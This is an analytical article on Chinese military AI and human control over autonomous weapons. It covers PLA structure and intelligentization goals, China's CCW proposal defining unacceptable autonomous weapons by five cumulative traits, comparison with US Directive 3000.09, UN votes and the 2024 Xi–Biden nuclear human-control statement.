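# Chinese military AI and human control over autonomous weapons

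## Intelligent warfare and the meaning of human control

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are buying and testing artificial intelligence (AI) for command, targeting, surveillance, translation and a growing range of uncrewed machines, from drone swarms to undersea vehicles. Chinese officials say weapons must stay under human control. But the ban China has proposed at the United Nations covers only a narrow class of weapons, and the PLA keeps secret how its own systems work. Outsiders therefore have to use speeches, military journals, purchase notices and footage to work out whether a person will decide when a Chinese weapon kills.

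### The PLA and who commands it

The PLA serves the Communist Party of China. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, dates the army's founding to 1927, 22 years before the Party won the civil war and proclaimed the People's Republic. The Party commands the PLA through the Central Military Commission, whose chair is Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and the country's president. The commission had 11 members when Xi came to power. After a series of purges, it has two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

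Four services sit below the commission: the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Rocket Force, which operates land-based missiles. Their headquarters recruit, train and equip troops, while five regional theater commands direct them in battle. The Eastern Theater Command would run a war over Taiwan. *A New Step in China's Military Reform* (Wuthnow, 2025) traces this division to reforms that Xi began in 2015 so that the services would fight as one force.

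Four smaller "arms" give the theaters specialized support. The Aerospace Force handles satellites and anti-satellite weapons. According to the US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Cyberspace Force covers hacking, electronic warfare, technical reconnaissance, psychological operations and influence operations. The Information Support Force runs and defends the PLA's own networks, and the Joint Logistic Support Force moves supplies. The first three took their present form in April 2024, when Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had held the space and cyber units since the end of 2015. The PLA never explained why. Some analysts suspected corruption, or that the force had always been meant as temporary; Wuthnow thinks it had become a redundant layer of management. Outsiders who have to guess at the reasons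 for such a visible change will know much less about the software inside a missile.

Of the four arms, the Information Support Force is the most closely connected to human control. It is responsible for keeping the PLA's networks working under attack, and operators need a communications link to approve or cancel a distant drone's strike.

### From mechanization to intelligentization

Official texts describe PLA modernization as three overlapping processes. Mechanization gives an infantry army vehicles, aircraft and ships. Informatization connects them with sensors, computers and networks, so that one unit can fire at what another has seen. Intelligentization, the newest, rebuilds the force around AI that interprets sensor data, proposes plans to commanders and steers uncrewed vehicles.

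Informatization has guided PLA planning since the mid-2000s. China's 2019 defense white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, examines that phrase. In March 2026 a military spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, listed intelligentization for the first time among the priorities of the defense budget, which is officially about $281 billion. Guo (2026) reported the change in *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读:新域新质作战力量是重点*, an article for the Party-owned *Global Times*, and asked the military commentator Zhang Junshe how far the PLA had come. Zhang Junshe said that mechanization was basically complete, informatization had made important progress, and intelligentization had only just begun.

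The goals come with three dates, whose wording the Department of War collects:

- By 2027, the centenary of the PLA, it should "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization".
- By 2035 it should "basically complete" its modernization.
- By 2049 it should consist of "world-class forces".

An outsider could not check whether China has met any of these goals, because "accelerate" has no defined endpoint and China has not published the main requirements behind the 2027 goal.

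Xi returned to the subject on July 30, 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leading body. Xi said the armed forces should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and develop their network information system so as to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". *Xi Focus* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, gives no date for that system. The speech mentions the 2027 goal separately, so reading it as an order for an intelligent force by 2027 would be a mistake. China's new five-year plan also mentions an "intelligentized military system", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*.

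Neither the English report nor the longer Chinese one, Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), mentions human control of weapons. In the Chinese report, Xi does want to ensure that the gun always obeys the Party, but this kind of control is political loyalty. A weapon that attacks without any operator's approval could satisfy that demand, provided that it did what the leadership intended.

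Much of this AI comes from civilian laboratories and companies, and the PLA gets access to it through a policy called military-civil fusion. The policy dates from the mid-2010s and aims to remove barriers between the defense industry and the rest of the economy, so that commercial advances reach the armed forces quickly. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration and Building of China's Strategic Power*, argues that Beijing shelved it by the end of that decade under foreign criticism and replaced it with a larger program, "national strategic integration", which it kept obscure until 2022. US government documents still use the older name. Xi told the Politburo in July 2026 that military modernization had to proceed through an integrated national strategic system. At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling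 Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, gathered 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 different winners, of which only 338 won more than once. Fusion has brought in new suppliers, but state-owned firms and research institutes with long ties to the PLA still lead.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate autonomous weapons sort them by a person's place in the sequence that ends in an attack. Suppose a drone patrols a stretch of coast in search of missile launchers. Its camera picks up a truck under a net. Software compares the image with stored examples, labels the truck a launcher and scores how good the match is. The drone follows the truck, calculates its position and readies a missile. Software may do all of this by itself under any of the arrangements, which differ in the next step.

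With a *human in the loop*, the sequence stops here. The drone sends the picture and the label to an operator at a ground station and cannot launch the missile until the operator approves the attack. If the operator is busy or jamming has cut the link, the drone does not fire.

With a *human on the loop*, the operator receives the same picture with a twenty-second countdown, after which the drone will fire unless the operator stops it. An operator who notices that the truck is carrying milk can stop the attack, but if the operator is looking at another screen, they have in effect allowed it. The designers must decide beforehand what the drone does if the link fails during the countdown.

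With a *human out of the loop*, nobody can step in. An officer chose the patrol area and the type of target before takeoff, and the drone finds and attacks the target itself. The officer may have chosen carefully, but did so before anyone could have known about this truck.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The drone meets that definition when the officer is on the loop or out of it, but not when the officer is in the loop. The airframe, camera and missile may be identical in all three cases, and the difference can come down to a software setting, so it is hard to tell from photographs whether a drone is autonomous. The phrase officials tend to use, "human control", is also ambiguous. It plainly covers an officer in the loop, and most people would extend it to an officer on the loop. A lawyer might stretch it to cover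 an officer out of the loop, by arguing that the officer's choices before takeoff count as control.

Even a human in the loop may contribute very little without enough time, information and authority to refuse a strike. If one operator answers for fifty drones and each sends one request a minute, the operator has 1.2 seconds per request, which is enough to press a button but not to check the target. Live video and a map of the surrounding buildings give an operator some chance of catching an error. An operator who sees only a red box marked "launcher, 94%" has to decide whether to trust the software in general. A lieutenant who must justify every refusal to a superior, but never an approval, will soon stop refusing. Without sufficient time, information and authority, human approval is nominal because the software in practice makes the choice, even though the records show a human decision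 for every strike.

The same problem arises with decision-support systems, which gather information and suggest targets or plans to a commander. These systems don't fire weapons, so they fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, but they affect which targets the commander considers. One stated reason the PLA wants such tools is to save commanders time. Wuthnow cites a PLA senior colonel who wrote that commanders in earlier wars spent 85 percent of their time processing information and 15 percent thinking about operations, and that an integrated command network would reverse the proportions. If that happened, commanders could consider proposed strikes more carefully before approving them. They might equally use the extra time to decide faster and strike more targets. The PLA's core operational concept, which the Department of War translates as Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, favors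 speed. It calls for using big data and AI to process vast amounts of information rapidly, so that joint forces can find and exploit weak points in the US military.

### What open evidence can show

Claims about Chinese military AI often conflate what China says, what it builds, and what it would do in a war. The evidence for each is different, and good evidence about one may tell us little about the others.

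The main sources for what China says are official statements and military writings. A statement by Xi or a ministry spokesman shows what position the leadership is willing to be held to in public. Small changes in wording can be informative, such as a new word in the list of budget priorities. But the leadership chooses which texts to release, and it does not publish the military strategic guidelines, the top-level document on how and when the PLA should use force. Military writings are franker, but their authority varies a great deal. An article by a colonel shows that an officer holds a view and that an editor would print it, while a textbook has more authority. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, treats the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from China's National Defense University, as the point at which intelligentized warfare became doctrine. That probably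 claims too much for a teaching text, which shows what officers learn but not what orders they would receive.

Evidence about what China builds starts with purchase notices. In a request for proposal, the PLA describes something it wants and invites companies to bid. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds these documents strikingly explicit, even about sensitive capabilities, and suggests that the PLA is probably trying to reach commercial firms that would not otherwise know what it needs. This practical motive makes the documents easier to trust. Still, requests and contract awards show only what the PLA wanted or agreed to buy, not whether the product worked or a unit received it. The most secret purchases presumably never appear in public.

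Patents describe mechanisms in more detail. An application may set out the whole chain from sensor to weapon, including any point at which an operator must confirm. It shows that someone worked out a method and wanted the rights to it. But universities and companies patent many things that nobody builds, so a patent alone is poor evidence of what the PLA has adopted and even weaker evidence of what it intends.

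Televised demonstrations, by contrast, can show that a machine exists and moves, but they can hide who or what is steering it and how many attempts failed before filming. Some footage does not even show that the machines exist. During an exercise at the end of 2025, the Eastern Theater Command released what Guo calls an "AI short video" of uncrewed systems operating in the air, on land, on the water and underwater. Such a video is good evidence of what the command wanted its audience to picture, but it provides very little evidence of which systems the command has.

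Several weak sources that agree can together provide fairly strong evidence. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Military Aerospace Force* pieced together the structure of that secretive force from thousands of recruitment notices, procurement documents, academic papers and news reports, none of them written for foreign analysts. Foreign governments also publish assessments that draw on secret intelligence, but readers cannot check them, and the most detailed come from the PLA's most likely opponent. For example, China's public statements of its 2027 goal refer to accelerating development, while the Department of War concludes that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of that year. The conclusion may well be right, but it is an inference about intent that no published Chinese goal states.

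There is almost no direct evidence on the third question, what China would do in a war. The PLA last fought a war in the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service, so there is no record of how its officers use AI in combat. There is some reason to expect that war would strain peacetime rules. PLA theorists write of "system destruction warfare", in which the side that preserves its own networks while wrecking the enemy's is likely to win. An opponent who thinks the same way will jam the links between Chinese drones and their operators. A drone that needs approval for each attack can then no longer attack, and its commander must either ground it or, if the software permits, let it attack by itself. We cannot tell from a promise of human control, even a sincere one, which the commander would choose. It would be more useful to know whether the drone can be set to attack by itself,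 who may switch that setting on, and whether units practice for losing the link.

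## China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon

China has told other governments which autonomous weapons it would ban, though it has not published how its own drones behave when they lose contact with an operator. It presented its position in Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to every interested state, does most of the work. China's fullest statement of its position is its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), a three-page document submitted to that group. Much of the argument over what China wants concerns two neighboring paragraphs in the paper.

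### Two categories and five traits

China starts from what it calls the "killing chain", the steps of observation, orientation, decision and action that end in an attack. It argues that autonomy at some of these steps need not cause indiscriminate harm, and that a drone which only gathers intelligence can be highly autonomous without raising humanitarian concerns. A general prohibition might therefore weaken countries' legitimate defenses. China proposes instead that states sort autonomous weapons into two categories, prohibit the unacceptable ones and regulate the acceptable ones. It gives an unacceptable weapon five basic characteristics:

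- **Lethality:** the weapon carries a sufficient lethal payload.
- **Autonomy:** human intervention and control are absent "during the entire process of executing a task".
- **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, "there is no way to terminate the operation".
- **Indiscriminate killing:** the weapon kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** the weapon learns by interacting with its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

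An acceptable weapon may also have a high degree of autonomy, but it is "always under human control". China says this means that people can use the weapon in a secure, reliable and manageable way and can suspend it at any time. The weapon must also comply with the basic law-of-war principles of distinction (telling combatants from civilians), proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain) and precaution.

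A weapon could select and attack targets by itself and still count as "always under human control", as long as an operator on the loop could suspend it at any time. Gerald Mako also concludes in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that China's position is closer to supervision than to human approval of every targeting decision.

Other governments have asked for more. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which collects states' views, lists several requirements for human control: enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, the power to limit its targets, area and running time, and the ability to interrupt it. Several states added that nominal human input is not enough. China's paper provides for trained personnel and a way to stop the weapon, but it does not mention the information an operator would need to decide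 when to stop it.

### An invented swarm

In a hypothetical example, an officer draws a box on a map, five kilometers on each side, and launches twenty small drones with explosive charges. Inside the box, the drones pick their own targets by looking for shapes that their software classifies as military vehicles. The officer can recall them by radio until the enemy jams the signal, after which nobody can. The jamming therefore moves the officer from on the loop to out of the loop. The drones switch themselves off 30 minutes after launch, and their software does not learn in flight.

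*Lethality* is easy. The drones carry explosives in order to destroy vehicles with people inside, so the swarm has this trait.

Whether the weapon meets the description of *autonomy* depends on what China means by a "task". If the task is the whole flight, the weapon doesn't meet it, because the officer had control for the first few minutes. If each attack is a separate task, every attack after the jamming meets it. The officer's choice of the box doesn't change this, because in the same paper China describes autonomous weapons as carrying out missions "assigned by human beings". If assigning a mission before launch were enough control to rule the trait out, no weapon would ever have it.

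*Impossibility of termination* is the hardest trait to judge. It is more sensible to ask whether a person can stop the weapon than whether it will stop by itself. On a literal reading, the swarm lacks the trait because its timer ends the operation after half an hour, but a flat battery ends every drone flight too, so hardly any aircraft could have the trait on that reading. Even if the test is whether a person can stop the weapon, a lawyer could deny that there was "no way" to terminate the swarm once started, because the officer could stop it for as long as the radio worked. But after the jamming, the officer could no longer stop it from attacking people inside the box.

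The swarm does not have the trait of *indiscriminate killing* as China describes it, because it attacks only inside the box and only what it identifies as military vehicles. It may mistake a school bus for a troop carrier, but it would still not be attacking regardless of targets. The law of war is stricter on this point. Mako points out in the Lieber Institute article that weapons outside China's unacceptable category could still break that law, for instance by failing to tell civilians from combatants reliably.

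*Evolution* is absent, since the software does not learn in flight.

The swarm certainly has one of the five traits, lacks two, and has the other two only on a reading that many lawyers would contest. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, the swarm does not qualify because it does not evolve, and the argument about jamming is irrelevant. If fewer are enough, the swarm is a strong candidate, because it can go on killing for most of half an hour with nobody able to intervene.

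The swarm doesn't meet China's definition of an acceptable weapon either, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, and nobody can suspend the swarm after the jamming. China's definitions leave a sizable gap between the two categories, although China presents them as covering all autonomous weapons. A weapon that nobody can stop falls into this gap if it does not learn or if it discriminates between targets. An army that expected an enemy to jam its links might plausibly want such a weapon.

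### Whether a weapon needs all five

China introduces its list with the words "should include but not limited to the following". In the next paragraph, it writes that weapons "with all of the five characteristics" clearly carry significant humanitarian risks, and that states could consider a legal instrument to prohibit them. The first phrase could support a broad ban, but Mako relies on the second and calls the traits cumulative, meaning that a weapon must have all five before the prohibition applies.

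To count as unacceptable, a weapon must have some combination of the five traits on China's list. A single trait cannot be enough, because lethality is on the list and a rifle is lethal. The only combination China mentions is all five.

The phrase "not limited to" supports the broad reading less than it seems to. If an unacceptable weapon must have every listed trait, adding a sixth would narrow the ban, because a weapon would have to meet one more condition. The phrase widens the ban only if the unlisted traits are alternatives to the listed ones, and China does not suggest that they are.

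A better argument for the broad reading rests on the word "clearly". Calling weapons with all five traits clearly dangerous does not imply that weapons with four are acceptable. China may have been describing the easy case and leaving the harder ones for negotiation. It invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, and in its May 2024 submission to the United Nations it offered to keep exploring the five traits with other states. This argument is logically sound, but the treaty China proposed in 2022 covers only weapons with all five traits. The cumulative reading is therefore the better guide to what China has offered to ban, while the open wording shows only that it has left itself room to accept a broader ban.

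China's proposed treaty would therefore not cover the invented swarm. The designer of a worse weapon could also easily keep it outside the treaty by freezing its software before takeoff, even if it had the other four traits.

### A ban on use or on development

Even for weapons it calls unacceptable, China has been readier to give up using them than building them.

*The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016) supported a binding protocol on issues related to the *use* of lethal autonomous weapons, and named the CCW's Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as its model. That protocol, adopted in 1995, bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not their development or production. China's reasons for supporting a new protocol also applied to development. It doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, held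 that they could not make proportionate decisions, and warned that both developing and using them would make war cheaper and more frequent.

The five traits appeared in a second paper in April 2018. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, noted that this paper no longer expressed support for a binding protocol and opposed any prejudged outcome that might impede the development of AI. But a few days later, on April 13, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, asked the delegation what the ban would cover. According to *Report on Activities*, by the campaign's coordinator (Wareham, 2018), the delegation answered that China supported banning the use of such weapons but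 not their development or production. This answer is the most direct evidence on the question.

A Chinese paper from December 2021 dealt with military AI in general. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, said it covered research, development, deployment and use. In the passages Xinhua quoted, China called for dialogue, regulation and an effective governance regime, but not for a ban on any weapon.

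China came closest to proposing a wider ban in its 2022 paper, where it wrote of an instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems" without limiting the prohibition to their use. Taken alone, those words could cover development. But China again gave the blinding-laser protocol as the example to follow, and it asked countries only for "self-restraint" in research and development. China took a similar line in a paper on the ethics of AI later that year, in which, according to the China Justice Observer, it urged governments to require researchers to abide by ethics and the relevant laws.

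The 2022 paper also changed how China used the five traits. In 2018 they defined a lethal autonomous weapon, so a weapon that lacked even one of them was outside the scope of the talks. In 2022 China defined the subject more broadly, as autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal payload, and used the traits to identify which of these were unacceptable. The hypothetical swarm would have fallen outside the 2018 definition. Under the 2022 scheme it is a weapon that states should regulate, although each state would decide on its own measures.

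China repeated the two-category scheme in May 2024 and warned that blanket bans or restrictions would undermine legitimate defense. Its next CCW paper, *Working paper* (2025), submitted for a meeting that November, mentions neither the traits of an unacceptable weapon nor a ban. The paper reviews the whole convention, including much on clearing landmines, and discusses autonomous weapons only briefly, to endorse the CCW as the best forum and urge substantive progress, so the omission is not evidence of a retreat. Mako reports that China kept the same threshold through the expert group's sessions in 2025.

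China has asked for a ban only on use. In 2018 it expressly excluded development and production from the ban, and its looser 2022 wording does not reverse that. Under such a treaty, the PLA could design, test and stockpile a weapon with all five traits, as long as it did not use it.

### Whether the ambiguity is deliberate

Kania argued in 2018 that China was being strategically ambiguous, which let it side publicly with the states that wanted a ban while keeping its freedom to build the weapons. On the day the delegation made its announcement in Geneva, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania also found a much broader concept in the PLA's dictionary of military terms. The 2011 edition describes an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, a description that would cover the hypothetical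 swarm.

Kania suggests that the PLA's doctrine of legal warfare may have motivated China's call for a ban. The doctrine treats international law as a way to restrict an opponent and undermine its legitimacy. A call for a ban might put more pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about the issue, than on China.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A dictionary and a treaty proposal have different purposes, and an army can define a type of weapon broadly without thinking that every weapon of that type should be banned. The air force contest did not contradict the announcement in Geneva, because the delegation had said that China would not give up development. Together, the contest and the announcement make China's position look unambitious but not dishonest.

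In 2018 Kania explained that the definition would not cover a weapon with limited human involvement or with a failsafe to shut it down. China still used nearly the same wording in 2022. It could have broadened the ban by dropping the trait of evolution or by writing that some of the traits would be enough, but it did neither and added the reference to "all of the five". This is good evidence that China intends the definition to be narrow, but poor evidence of bad faith, because a government that sincerely wanted a narrow ban would have done the same.

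The Chinese delegates do not accept that the definition is narrow. The political scientists Qiao-Franco and Bode interviewed delegates to the expert group for their 2023 paper, *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they judge that the definition sets an extremely high threshold for regulation. They report that the Chinese delegates, in reply, thought technology was advancing so rapidly that weapons with no human oversight could soon be a reality, especially in advanced countries such as the United States.

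The delegates' reply has some merit. The blinding-laser protocol is a precedent for banning a weapon before armies rely on it, and in a forum that works by consensus, a narrow ban on something horrifying may be the only kind the major powers would accept. The reply also suggests that at least some delegates had American weapons in mind and were not just protecting Chinese ones. But the delegates defend only the traits concerned with human oversight. It is easy to imagine an unsupervised weapon, such as the hypothetical swarm once jamming starts, but much harder to see why anyone would build one that also kills regardless of target and develops abilities its makers did not expect. The definition is narrow because it requires all of these traits together, and the reply, at least as the post quotes it, does not address that.

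Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to send fully autonomous "killer robots" into battle, because its command culture is centralized and reluctant to trust even human subordinates with much freedom. Kania also judged that the PLA seemed less troubled than others by having a person on the loop instead of in it. If both judgments are right, China's proposed ban covers weapons the PLA does not want and still allows the supervised autonomy it does want. The proposal need not be deceptive, since states often propose to ban things they can easily do without.

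### The American rule on human judgment

The Pentagon issued the main US rule, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It covers far more weapons than China's proposed treaty does, but bans none outright. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding when and where to launch a weapon and what it may attack. The weapon must then keep to the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, break off or request further input from an operator. Senior officials must review many kinds of autonomous weapon before development begins and again before a unit receives them.

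The invented swarm might well pass a review under the directive. Its box and 30-minute timer are the kind of limits the directive requires, and the officer's decision to launch could count as appropriate judgment if reviewers trusted the software to recognize military vehicles. The same swarm falls between China's categories of acceptable and unacceptable weapons. China's standard for acceptable weapons is arguably stricter than the directive on this point, because it requires that people be able to suspend the weapon at any time, which a timer does not let them do.

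The directive, however, binds the Pentagon's own staff and identifies the officials who must sign. The Pentagon can change it or waive parts of it, but outsiders know what the procedure is. China's paper proposes a standard for other governments to discuss and does not state that the PLA follows it. As a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, China is legally required to review new weapons, but Mako notes in the Lieber Institute article that it reveals very little about those reviews, and that other major powers also share little about such weapons. People outside China cannot tell which official would have to approve a Chinese version of the swarm, or whether that official would ask about jamming.

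In 2016 China complained that "human judgement", the Pentagon's phrase, and "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase, were too vague to replace a strict definition of the human role. The complaint was fair, because the American rule requires "appropriate" human judgement, and that word leaves nearly everything open. But according to Mako, Chinese delegates have since used "appropriate" themselves to describe the human involvement they want in weapons the ban would not cover.

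### Votes in New York and the 2026 review conference

China has said for a decade that it would support a binding treaty of some kind, but it has not voted for resolutions that would bring one closer. The UN General Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions are not binding, but they pass by majority, so no single government can block them. China abstained on the first, in 2023. It abstained again on November 6, 2025, in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, while the United States and Russia voted against. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 156 votes in favor, 5 against and 8 abstentions. The full Assembly then adopted the text by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the General Assembly's record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

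Timing is a more likely reason for China's 2025 abstention than the choice of forum. Mako quotes a Chinese statement of October 2025 that supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and understands this to mean after states have agreed on what the weapons are and which of them the rules should cover. In its May 2024 submission, China warned that a "hasty attempt to start over again" elsewhere could damage the talks in Geneva. That would explain some reluctance about the Assembly's 2024 resolution, which set up additional talks in New York. It explains the 2025 abstention less well, because that resolution called on the CCW, the forum China prefers, to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations.

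The expert group had worked toward such an agreement since 2023, when CCW states told it to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding the instrument's form. Its Dutch chair drafted a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries declared the text a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that more than 70 did a year later. The group finished in early September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes the result as a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, agreed by nearly 130 countries, and a first step toward talks on a possible treaty.

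The treaty's members then held a review conference, which ended on November 21, 2026, without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. According to the legal news site Jurist, they gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is done. The United States favored voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough, and Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to Russian opposition. Jurist cites a count by Stop Killer Robots that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack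 of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Jurist blames "major military powers, including the US and Russia" and does not describe China's stance, so it is unclear whether China argued for a stronger mandate, against one, or neither. Under the consensus rule, China must at least have chosen not to block the compromise. The compromise also suits China's position since 2016 because it keeps the work in the CCW, puts drafting before any decision on legal force, and does not require China to commit to a date.

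The September text makes it harder for China to keep saying that definitions must come first. During the drafting in 2027 and 2028, Chinese delegates will have to say which weapons the instrument should prohibit, and a useful test will be whether they still require the trait of evolution. If they do, almost any weapon whose software stays fixed in flight will remain outside the ban. Dropping the requirement could begin to extend the ban to weapons like the hypothetical swarm.

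## China's pledges on nuclear weapons and military AI

China has also made promises about military AI outside the CCW, in meetings with American presidents, in a government white paper and in answers to reporters. None of them is a treaty. The most specific promise is about nuclear weapons.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

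The Chinese and US governments published separate accounts instead of a joint text. The sentence on nuclear weapons is almost the same in the White House's account and in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The White House added that both leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's main account leaves this out, but the ministry included it a few hours later in a list of common understandings, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). So China accepted both sentences but gave the one on military AI less prominence. Xinhua's short news item *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) worded the nuclear pledge as human control "instead of AI", which makes its purpose clearer than either government's main account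 does.

The statement is political. It sets no date, includes no inspections and does not require either country to change any system. Sullivan said that neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, and called the principle "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

The pledge is still more specific than anything else China has promised on military AI, because it names one kind of weapon and one decision. A system that could launch a nuclear missile without a human decision would clearly violate it. Specific terms were probably easier to agree on for nuclear weapons than for drones, because very few people can order a nuclear strike and neither military had to give up a weapon it wanted.

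### Warning, advice and conventional strikes

The Lima pledge covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind that decision. Suppose a satellite detects several bursts of heat. Software compares them with stored examples and reports, with 95 percent confidence, that forty missiles will land in twenty minutes. A second program lists possible responses and ranks immediate retaliation first. The leader has a few minutes to choose and orders a launch. A person made the decision, as the pledge requires, but software supplied both the warning and the options, and the leader had no time to check either. The heat might have been sunlight reflected off clouds, which caused a false Soviet missile warning in 1983.

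France, the United Kingdom and the United States have endorsed a broader principle. Their joint statement, quoted in *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026), a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing", which has no equivalent in the Lima statement, extends the principle to early warning and to advice for leaders. AI could still be used in both, but people would have to be involved before the final choice.

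The pledge also does not apply to attacks on nuclear forces with conventional weapons. China's deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving a first strike to retaliate, and it protects some of them by moving their launchers around. AI that sifts satellite images quickly could find those launchers, and ordinary precision missiles could then destroy them. Nobody would have decided to use a nuclear weapon at that point, but the country losing its launchers might fire its remaining missiles while it still could. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts consider this shift in favor of the attacker one of AI's most destabilizing effects on nuclear deterrence, and worry particularly about American surveillance of China's launchers on land and at sea.

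Such an attack could also happen by accident. Nuclear and conventional forces sometimes share bases or command networks, which specialists call entanglement. Without either government breaking its Lima pledge, a drone that selects its own targets might destroy a communications post that its programmers had classified as conventional, and the other side might mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

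According to Yuan, Beijing has promoted agreements that would prohibit AI-enabled weapons from attacking another country's strategic assets. Such an agreement would close much of this gap. It would also help China more than the United States, since China has the smaller arsenal and more reason to fear losing it in a first strike.

### AI in China's nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications are the sensors, networks and procedures leaders use to learn of an attack and send orders to nuclear forces. China is modernizing its own, but Yuan found very little public information on how much AI they contain. There are reports of AI in systems connected to nuclear command, and Chinese interest in using AI for early warning and command covers both nuclear and conventional forces. PLA analysts also study how the United States and Russia are adding AI to their nuclear systems.

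Yuan writes that Chinese experts writing on the subject have relatively low trust in AI and emphasize human intervention. They worry that software will make errors nobody can explain, that leaders will miscalculate because they have too little time, and that tampered data will cause an escalation neither side wanted. For example, an opponent might corrupt an image-recognition program's training data so that the program misidentifies missile launchers. The experts generally expect AI to affect conventional weapons more than nuclear ones, and see no clear sign that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI in charge of its nuclear weapons.

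This literature is reasonable evidence of what Chinese specialists fear, but weak evidence of what the Rocket Force has installed. Yuan notes that there is no detailed public discussion of China's own work in this area.

The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025) describes nuclear command as highly centralized, with units acting strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission. Leaders who restrict the launch decision to so few people have little reason to delegate it to software. But the white paper also says that China is improving its strategic early warning and its capacity for "rapid response". Both require processing a lot of data very quickly, so China could plausibly use AI for them, and the Lima pledge covers neither.

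### The white paper and "human primacy"

The same white paper contains China's broadest promise about other weapons. It states that "human primacy must be upheld", that people must bear ultimate responsibility, and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions".

This covers many more weapons than the Lima statement, but its requirements are weaker. The paper does not define "relevant", and the stated purpose is to stop weapons from taking unauthorized actions. By that standard, the officer who launched the hypothetical swarm authorized every attack inside the box, including those after the jamming. "Ultimate responsibility" is just as loose, since an officer can be held responsible for a strike afterward without having approved the target.

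The white paper is a unilateral statement of policy. It comes from the information office of the State Council, China's cabinet, which does not command the PLA, so it sets out China's position for foreign governments but is not an order to any military unit. Its long chapter on nuclear weapons restates China's promise never to use them first, but the paper does not repeat the Lima pledge. The omission does not withdraw the pledge, though a white paper would have been the natural place to make it standing national policy.

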